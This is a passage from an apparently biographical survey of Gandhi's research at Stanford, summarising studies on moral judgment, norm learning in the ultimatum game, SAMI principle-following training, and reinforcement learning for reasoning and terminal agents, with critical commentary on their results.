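The first experiment, with 80 people, checked that GPT-4 had paired mild harms with mild benefits and severe harms with great benefits. In the second, 100 people judged ten of the mild scenarios in all eight conditions, rating whether the action was permissible and whether the agent intended the harm.

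People judged avoidable harm less permissible and more intentional than unavoidable harm, with estimated effects of 0.24 and 0.33. The effects were 0.09 and 0.19 for harm as a means rather than a side effect. Whether the agent acted or failed to act made no clear difference, although earlier psychological studies had found one. Fränken and colleagues call the effects rather weak and suggest that readers may have assumed someone else would renovate the park if Noor did not. Another possible reason is that closing a park does not seem to be a means of improving it. GPT-4 could not reliably tell means from side effects when it wrote both at once, so the researchers had it write them separately and supervised that step.

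GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 showed the same general pattern as people. Their permissibility ratings correlated with human ratings more strongly than their intention ratings did, partly because the models often rated intention as neutral or gave it the lowest possible rating. The two models' ratings correlated at 0.63 for permissibility and 0.30 for intention.

Gandhi's homepage also lists a 2024 preprint, *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*. Affective cognition is reasoning about what people feel and why.

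### Learning a norm by watching

BigToM and OffTheRails measure what models infer or judge. In *Social Contract AI* (2023), Fränken, Kwok and colleagues instead tried to get an assistant to adopt a group's norm after seeing how the group's members behave. Fränken led this work too, and Gandhi was the fourth of nine authors.

The experiments used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. The simulated players were copies of GPT-4 with a shared instruction, such as "be selfish when making offers". Selfish players offered nothing, and altruistic ones offered everything.

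The assistant consisted of two more copies of GPT-4. After each round, one copy read a record of eight games between players and two involving the assistant, then wrote a short general principle intended to make the assistant behave like the players. The other copy played the next round with this principle but no memory of earlier games. No weights changed, so the assistant learned only through revisions to the principle. Each simulation ran for five rounds, and the researchers ran 20 simulations for each setting.

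The assistant's offers closely matched the group's after one revision. When 80% of the players were selfish and 20% altruistic, each assistant followed a single norm, with about 80% of runs producing a selfish assistant and 20% an altruistic one. Rude language slowed the learning of an altruistic norm, and the assistant still did not fully match the players after five rounds.

The main failure occurred with unfamiliar goods. An assistant that had learned to be selfish with dollars still relied heavily on its initial altruistic principle when offering medicine. In a similar test, it kept 11 litres of baby formula and offered 22, explaining that infants' well-being mattered more than money. Fränken and colleagues count this as poor generalisation, which is correct if the norm is to be selfish with everything. But the assistant had seen only how people divided other goods, and a human observer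 might also expect them to treat medicine differently.

### SAMI: training a model to follow written principles

A more direct approach is to write the principles down, as in Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022. It uses the principles to generate judgments about which responses are better, then trains a model on those judgments through reinforcement learning. In *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (2024), Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues sought to avoid using such judgments. Gandhi was fourth of six authors, and the second, Eric Zelikman, was another of Goodman's students.

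Their method, SAMI, assumes that a model trained only to predict text already has some weak connection between principles and behaviour. One model writes principles and their opposites, which the researchers combine into short "constitutions". The model being trained answers each query under different constitutions. SAMI then increases the mutual information between constitutions and responses, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other and is zero if the model ignores the constitution.

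Because the researchers could not compute this quantity exactly, they maximised an estimate. For a query x with C constitutions c_j and a response y_j to each, it is

(1/2C) × Σ_j [log(π(y_j | x, c_j) / mean_k π(y_k | x, c_j)) + log(π(y_j | x, c_j) / mean_k π(y_j | x, c_k))]

where π is the probability the model assigns to a response. The first term compares the responses under one constitution, and the second compares the constitutions for one response.

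Suppose there are two constitutions for summaries, and the model assigns these relative probabilities:

| | Short summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|
| "Be concise" | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| "Include every detail" | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The matching pairs are on the diagonal. Dividing each by its row total gives 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and 0.4/0.7 = 0.57. Dividing each by its column total gives 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 and 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. The loss is the average negative logarithm of these four numbers, about 0.41. A model that ignored the constitutions would have a loss of log 2, or 0.69, so the estimated mutual information is 0.69 − 0.41 = 0.28. Training increases the diagonal entries relative to the others, which lowers the loss.

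The method takes very little training. Fränken and colleagues ran three rounds, with two, four and six updates for the smaller models. In each round they started again from the original model and trained it on responses from the latest one. Training for too long could make the model produce gibberish.

GPT-4 then compared pairs of responses and chose the one that better followed the desired principles. The table shows how often it preferred the SAMI-trained model to the same model before training, and to Mistral 7B Instruct, which had undergone standard training to follow instructions:

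| Model and task | Writer of the principles | Wins against itself before SAMI, % | Wins against Mistral 7B Instruct, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, helpfulness | Claude Opus | 66 | 54 |
| Mistral 7B, harmlessness | Claude Opus | 77 | 57 |
| Mistral 7B, summaries | Mistral 7B Instruct | 71 | 47 |
| Mistral 7B, summaries | Claude Opus | 70 | 44 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, summaries | Mistral 7B Instruct | 63 | 65 |
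| Mixtral 8x7B, summaries | Claude Opus | 62 | 68 |

The improvement over the original models is clear. For example, Mistral 7B originally explained how to pick a lock, but after SAMI it recommended a locksmith. The evidence that SAMI beats standard instruction training is weaker. With 250 queries per test, 54% is only a little over one standard error above chance. On summaries, Mistral 7B after SAMI lost to the instruction-trained version, and the larger Mixtral model was already slightly ahead of that version before SAMI.

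In a further test, Llama 3 70B learned from a more varied set of 15 principles, such as writing like a pirate. When it could reason before answering, it beat its original version 68% of the time on those principles and 67% of the time on five it had not seen in training. This suggests that it had learned something about following principles in general.

*An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (2024) tested SAMI on Llama 3.1 8B. SAMI beat direct preference optimisation, a standard method that learns from preferred and rejected answers, in 57.5% of comparisons of how well responses followed principles. But the researchers had given up on having the model generate its own training responses and used responses from a stronger model instead, so the result does not confirm that a model can improve itself this way.

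### Whose norms an assistant should follow

In *Social Contract AI*, Gandhi and his eight co-authors point out that written constitutions may favour the preferences of their creators. They propose that an assistant should learn norms from the people it serves, not from researchers, and hope that simulations will help design "more democratic and representative guiding norms". This leaves open what to do when the group's norm is bad. They warn in their prompt that the inferred principles might not be "the most ethically just ones", and the assistant did learn to be selfish. The method also offers no compromise when members disagree, since each assistant settled on one side.

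*Procedural Dilemma Generation* raises the question of which moral values language models should learn but does not try to answer it. It compares models with human ratings, which can show whether a model agrees with people but not whether either is right.

SAMI's objective rewards a model just as much for following a harmful constitution as a harmless one, and the training included both. Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that the method could help train models to follow harmful principles. They consider it more likely to be useful, because developers can more easily steer a model away from misuse if it follows principles well. As a precaution, they did not publish the models' responses to the dialogue queries, some of which asked for harmful content.

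## How language models learn to reason, and the move to a postdoctoral post (2023 to 2026)

SAMI trained models on their own responses. Gandhi's other main line of work in Goodman's lab applied a similar idea to reasoning. A model writes out its attempts at a problem, and researchers train it on the good ones. The hard part is telling which attempts are good, because a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

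### Checking every step

In *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023), Gabriel Poesia, Gandhi, Zelikman and Goodman tried to solve this problem for logic. Poesia led the work at Stanford. Zelikman and Goodman later co-founded the company humans&.

The paper builds on Zelikman's Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) of 2022. In STaR, a model solves problems step by step, and researchers then train it on the solutions that reached the right answer. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. STaR works poorly on true-or-false questions, because a model that guesses is right half the time and is then trained on the faulty reasoning behind those correct guesses.

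Poesia and colleagues added a tool called LogicGuide to language models. The model first translates a problem's assumptions into formal notation. To draw a conclusion, it must then choose from a list of every statement that follows in one step, which a theorem-proving program generates. This ensures that each inference is valid, but the model can still translate the assumptions incorrectly.

In one problem, Sam is a snake, and the deliberately odd rules imply that Sam is also a sheep. LogicGuide allowed GPT-3.5 to write "Sam is a sheep" because the step was valid. GPT-3.5 then wrote that this contradicted Sam's being a snake, and stopped without solving the problem. LogicGuide can prevent invalid steps, but it can't keep a model from rejecting a valid step or ensure that it chooses useful ones.

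With LogicGuide, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were nearly perfect on PrOntoQA, a set of problems that includes false and invented rules, and their accuracy on ProofWriter rose from chance to about 80%. The smaller LLaMA 13B gained 10 to 20 percentage points on the PrOntoQA problems with false or invented rules but got worse on ProofWriter, where its translations were often inconsistent.

The tool also helped models learn from their own solutions. Ordinary STaR gave LLaMA 13B no meaningful improvement on PrOntoQA. Training on all LogicGuide solutions with the right answer raised the model's accuracy from 72% to 80% after one round, and keeping only those with a certified answer raised it to as much as 86%. GPT-3.5 also improved on exam questions that it answered without the tool. It scored 52.5% originally, 58.3% after training on 120 of its own unguided solutions, and 65% after training on 120 guided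 ones.

### Learning from dead ends

LogicGuide works only on problems that a model can translate into logic. In *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024), Gandhi led Lee and other colleagues in trying to teach a model the process of searching for a solution, without using an outside tool. Most text shows finished solutions, so a language model's training data contains few examples of someone making a mistake and recovering from it.

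The test was Countdown, a number game in which the player combines four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. The player chooses from six pairs of numbers at the first step, three at the second and one at the third, with four possible operations each time. That makes 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 possible routes.

Suppose the numbers are 74, 24, 36 and 44, and the target is 18. A perfect solution takes three lines: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, and 98 − 80 = 18. One of the paper's written searches goes like this:

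1. It lists five first moves. One is 74 − 44 = 30, which leaves 24, 36 and 30. Another is 44 − 36 = 8, which leaves 74, 24 and 8.
2. It goes back to each of the five and lists five second moves, which gives 25 pairs of numbers.
3. It goes back to the first pair, 30 and 12, which came from 36 − 24 = 12. It tries 30 − 12 and gets 18.

Gandhi and colleagues used 12 simple search strategies to generate 500,000 searches of this kind, of which only 57% reached the target. They trained one model on these searches and another on 500,000 perfect solutions, both from scratch and with 250 million parameters. On puzzles with new sets of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% and the other solved 25.73%, even though the search model's training data contained far fewer correct solutions.

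They then improved the search model with reinforcement learning. Three rounds of STaR added about 5 percentage points, and a method that also rewarded shorter searches added about 6. The improved models solved about 36% of a set of training puzzles that the search strategies had failed to solve when the data was made, and about 4% of the puzzles that none of the 12 strategies could solve. The 4% is better evidence that the models had found new ways to search, since switching between known strategies could explain some of the 36%.

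The main comparison gives the search model an advantage, because it can try many routes in a single long answer while the other model gets one short attempt. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) gave both kinds of model the same amount of computation, so the one trained on direct solutions could make many attempts. It then beat the search model on Countdown but lost on Sudoku, where solutions take many more steps. The search model had learned inefficient search patterns from its training data.

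Reinforcement learning raised the score of Qin and colleagues' search model on Countdown to nearly 70%, above the 57% scored by the program it had imitated. The direct model got better at its first attempt, but its attempts became so similar that extra ones helped less. Learning to search may therefore matter most as preparation for further training.

Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, proved a related result for a simple maze with W branches. Each branch is a chain of K links, and each link consists of L parallel paths. A model trained only on shortest routes never learns to leave a dead end. On its way back, it repeatedly faces L paths towards the dead end and one towards the exit, so the expected time to reach a target grows in proportion to W × L^K. After reinforcement learning, it grows in proportion to W × K. For W = 3, K = 3 and L = 5,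 these expressions equal 375 and 9. They also showed that a model can learn to backtrack by imitating the routes of the model trained with reinforcement learning, which is close to what Gandhi and colleagues did with written searches.

*Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) combined the two kinds of training data by using failed searches as the lead-up to each step of the best solution.

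### Why Qwen improved and Llama did not

Gandhi was again first author of *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), in which he, Chakravarthy and colleagues returned to Countdown to compare two existing models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Both started out poor at the game and underwent the same reinforcement learning. After about 30 training steps, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. After 250 steps, Qwen solved about 60% of puzzles and Llama about 30%.

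Gandhi and colleagues looked for the cause in four behaviours. In a puzzle that asks for 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, they might look like this:

- Verification: checking that (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 really is 32.
- Backtracking: giving up on 30 + 25 = 55 and trying a different first step.
- Subgoal setting: deciding to make an 8 first.
- Backward chaining: starting from the target and noticing that 32 = 8 × 4.

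Qwen showed all four more often than Llama even before the training. This matters because reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already does. In its basic form, the average change to the model is

E[r(y) × ∇ log π(y)]

where y is an attempt, r(y) is its reward and π(y) is the probability that the model produces it. The gradient ∇ is the direction of change that makes the attempt more likely. Attempts that the model never makes contribute nothing. If a model backtracked in one attempt out of 1,000 and made four attempts at each puzzle, about 99.6% of puzzles would offer no backtracking to reward.

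To test this explanation, the researchers primed the models before reinforcement learning by briefly training them on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These solutions showed chosen behaviours, always including backtracking. Llama then improved at least as much as Qwen. When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two.

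One control removed the reasoning, and the other replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length. Llama stayed at about 30% to 35% in both, so longer answers alone were not enough. In another test, every example had the right behaviours but reached a wrong answer, and Llama did just as well as with correct examples.

These examples all came from Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried ordinary mathematical text. They selected documents showing the four behaviours from OpenWebMath, a collection of web pages, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. After further training on this material, Llama matched Qwen. A control set of documents with little sign of the behaviours gave only limited improvement.

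The paper concludes that the behaviours are a cause of self-improvement, and its experiments support this for Countdown. They give less support to its stronger suggestion that the behaviours are necessary. The controls show that filler and ordinary mathematical text do not produce the same improvement, but some other kind of preparation might.

### Tests of the explanation

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, controlled the amount of backtracking more precisely. They wrote examples in which the solver went wrong and recovered a fixed number of times, trained models on them, and then applied reinforcement learning. The table shows the models' final accuracy:

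| Recoveries in each example | Qwen2.5-3B, % | Qwen2.5-7B, % | Llama-3.2-3B, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown: 0 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 37.6 |
| Countdown: 1 | 69.7 | 59.4 | 63.0 |
| Countdown: 2 | 60.8 | 57.7 | 48.2 |
| Countdown: 3 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 44.4 |
| Sudoku: 0 | 14.4 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Sudoku: 1 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 23.4 |
| Sudoku: 5 | 28.9 | 32.1 | 25.2 |
| Sudoku: 10 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 26.9 |

Llama did about as well as the Qwen models after the same preparation, as Gandhi and colleagues would predict. But more backtracking did not always help, and on Arc-1D, an easier task about patterns in a row of cells, all three models did best without any. Gandhi and colleagues had expected the useful behaviours to vary by task.

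Cai and colleagues also found that reasoning with wrong answers could still be useful preparation. But training largely failed when they shuffled the examples so that each puzzle was paired with the reasoning for a different one.

A rival explanation for Qwen's success is that it had already seen the test questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8%. Neither model could do this on a newer benchmark. Memorisation might also explain why random rewards improved Qwen's performance on MATH-500. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave a steady improvement.

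This is a good reason to distrust comparisons of Qwen and Llama on old mathematics benchmarks. But it does not explain why priming helped Llama on Countdown, though it could help explain where Qwen's habits came from. Cai and colleagues suspect that Qwen's occasional self-correction on Countdown comes from its original training data.

The dispute over random rewards continues. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes three competing explanations and calls the question open. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random rewards also helped Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle, so the contrast between the two model families depends partly on the task.

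Other studies support the more general idea that reinforcement learning builds on what a model can already do. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got right only after brief reinforcement learning. The original model could solve all 29 when given 64 tries at each. The paper adds that longer training can produce modest improvements in reasoning itself. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), early versions of the OLMo-2 model barely improved even with correct rewards, but later versions did improve. The paper attributes the difference to basic knowledge of the task, which Gandhi and colleagues had tried to keep out of their comparison by choosing Countdown.

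Visible signs of careful thought may not be what matters. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, examined 15,282 answers from 15 models. Models trained to reason at length corrected themselves in roughly 21% to 55% of answers, compared with 3% to 15% for the others. But text-only models were just 12.4 percentage points more accurate when they corrected themselves, and 13.9 points less accurate when they expressed uncertainty. They were 79.6 points more accurate when their confidence matched the quality of their reasoning, which was one of the strongest signs of a correct answer. That figure may be inflated, because the model that judged the answers could see the correct solution.

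These are correlations, and hard problems may cause both self-correction and mistakes. When Nyandwi and colleagues compared several answers that one reasoning model gave to the same question, those with self-correction were right 27 percentage points more often. This result fits Gandhi and colleagues' account better than the overall figure does.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a Qwen model that solved 10.00% of competition problems on a single try with a version that solved 19.32% after reinforcement learning. They let the original model write the answers but substituted the trained model's word, or part of a word, wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected about 4% of the text and raised the score to 18.44%. Just making the original model begin with "Alright" raised it to 13.23%. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait"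 did not reproduce the benefit of the later substitutions. A model apparently has to reconsider at the right moment, which could also be why meaningless filler did not help Llama.

### Practice for agents

Reinforcement learning also needs many problems with answers that a computer can check. *Big-Math*, one of the 2025 preprints on Gandhi's homepage, is a collection of mathematics problems for this purpose. Two other preprints from that year are *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, on teaching models to think through a problem, and *BoxingGym*, a benchmark for designing experiments and discovering models from the results.

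In *Endless Terminals* (2026), Gandhi, Garg and colleagues turned to agents that work in a terminal, the text window in which a user types commands to a computer. Gandhi led the project and did part of it during a summer internship at Microsoft Research. Existing collections had at most hundreds of tasks, and people had to write them. The new system produces tasks automatically in four stages:

1. A language model writes a task, such as analysing a log file, and a hidden description of the correct result.
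2. It builds a small, isolated computer system for the task and tests whether the necessary files and programs are there. If the tests fail, it has up to three rounds to fix the problem.
3. It writes tests for the finished task and checks that they fail before anyone has done the work.
4. OpenAI's o3 model tries the task 16 times. The system keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.

About half the candidates failed the last stage, leaving 3,255 tasks. Gandhi and colleagues trained three models on them, with a reward of 1 if the final tests passed and 0 otherwise. They then tested the models on new tasks from the same system and on two outside collections:

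| Tasks solved before and after training, % | New tasks from the same system | OpenThinker tasks | TerminalBench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 → 18.2 | 0.0 → 1.0 | 0.0 → 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7 → 53.3 | 3.9 → 8.5 | 2.2 → 3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, already trained on terminal tasks | 42.6 → 59.0 | 9.7 → 10.2 | 1.1 → 6.7 |

The models clearly learned to do the generated tasks, but little of this carried over to tasks written by people. TerminalBench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so the second model improved by only about one task. Gandhi and colleagues call the improvements on this benchmark substantial, which is fair only for the third model. They cite a score of 42.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a comparison, but it had more turns and a more elaborate set-up. The last stage discards every task that o3 cannot solve, which also limits what the method can achieve.

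Even after practice with thousands of tasks, the third model did not reliably abandon an approach that was not working, a failure that recalls the earlier work on backtracking. In 39% of the TerminalBench tasks it never solved, it got stuck repeating the same commands. After a first error, 49% of its commands were distinct in successful attempts, compared with 18% in attempts that ended in such a loop.

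### The postdoctoral post

According to Gandhi's homepage in February 2026, the doctorate was still in progress. By August, Gandhi had moved to the postdoctoral post. Stanford University lists Michael Bernstein, who works on human-computer interaction, as research mentor, and Diyi Yang, who works on language technology and its social uses, as faculty sponsor.
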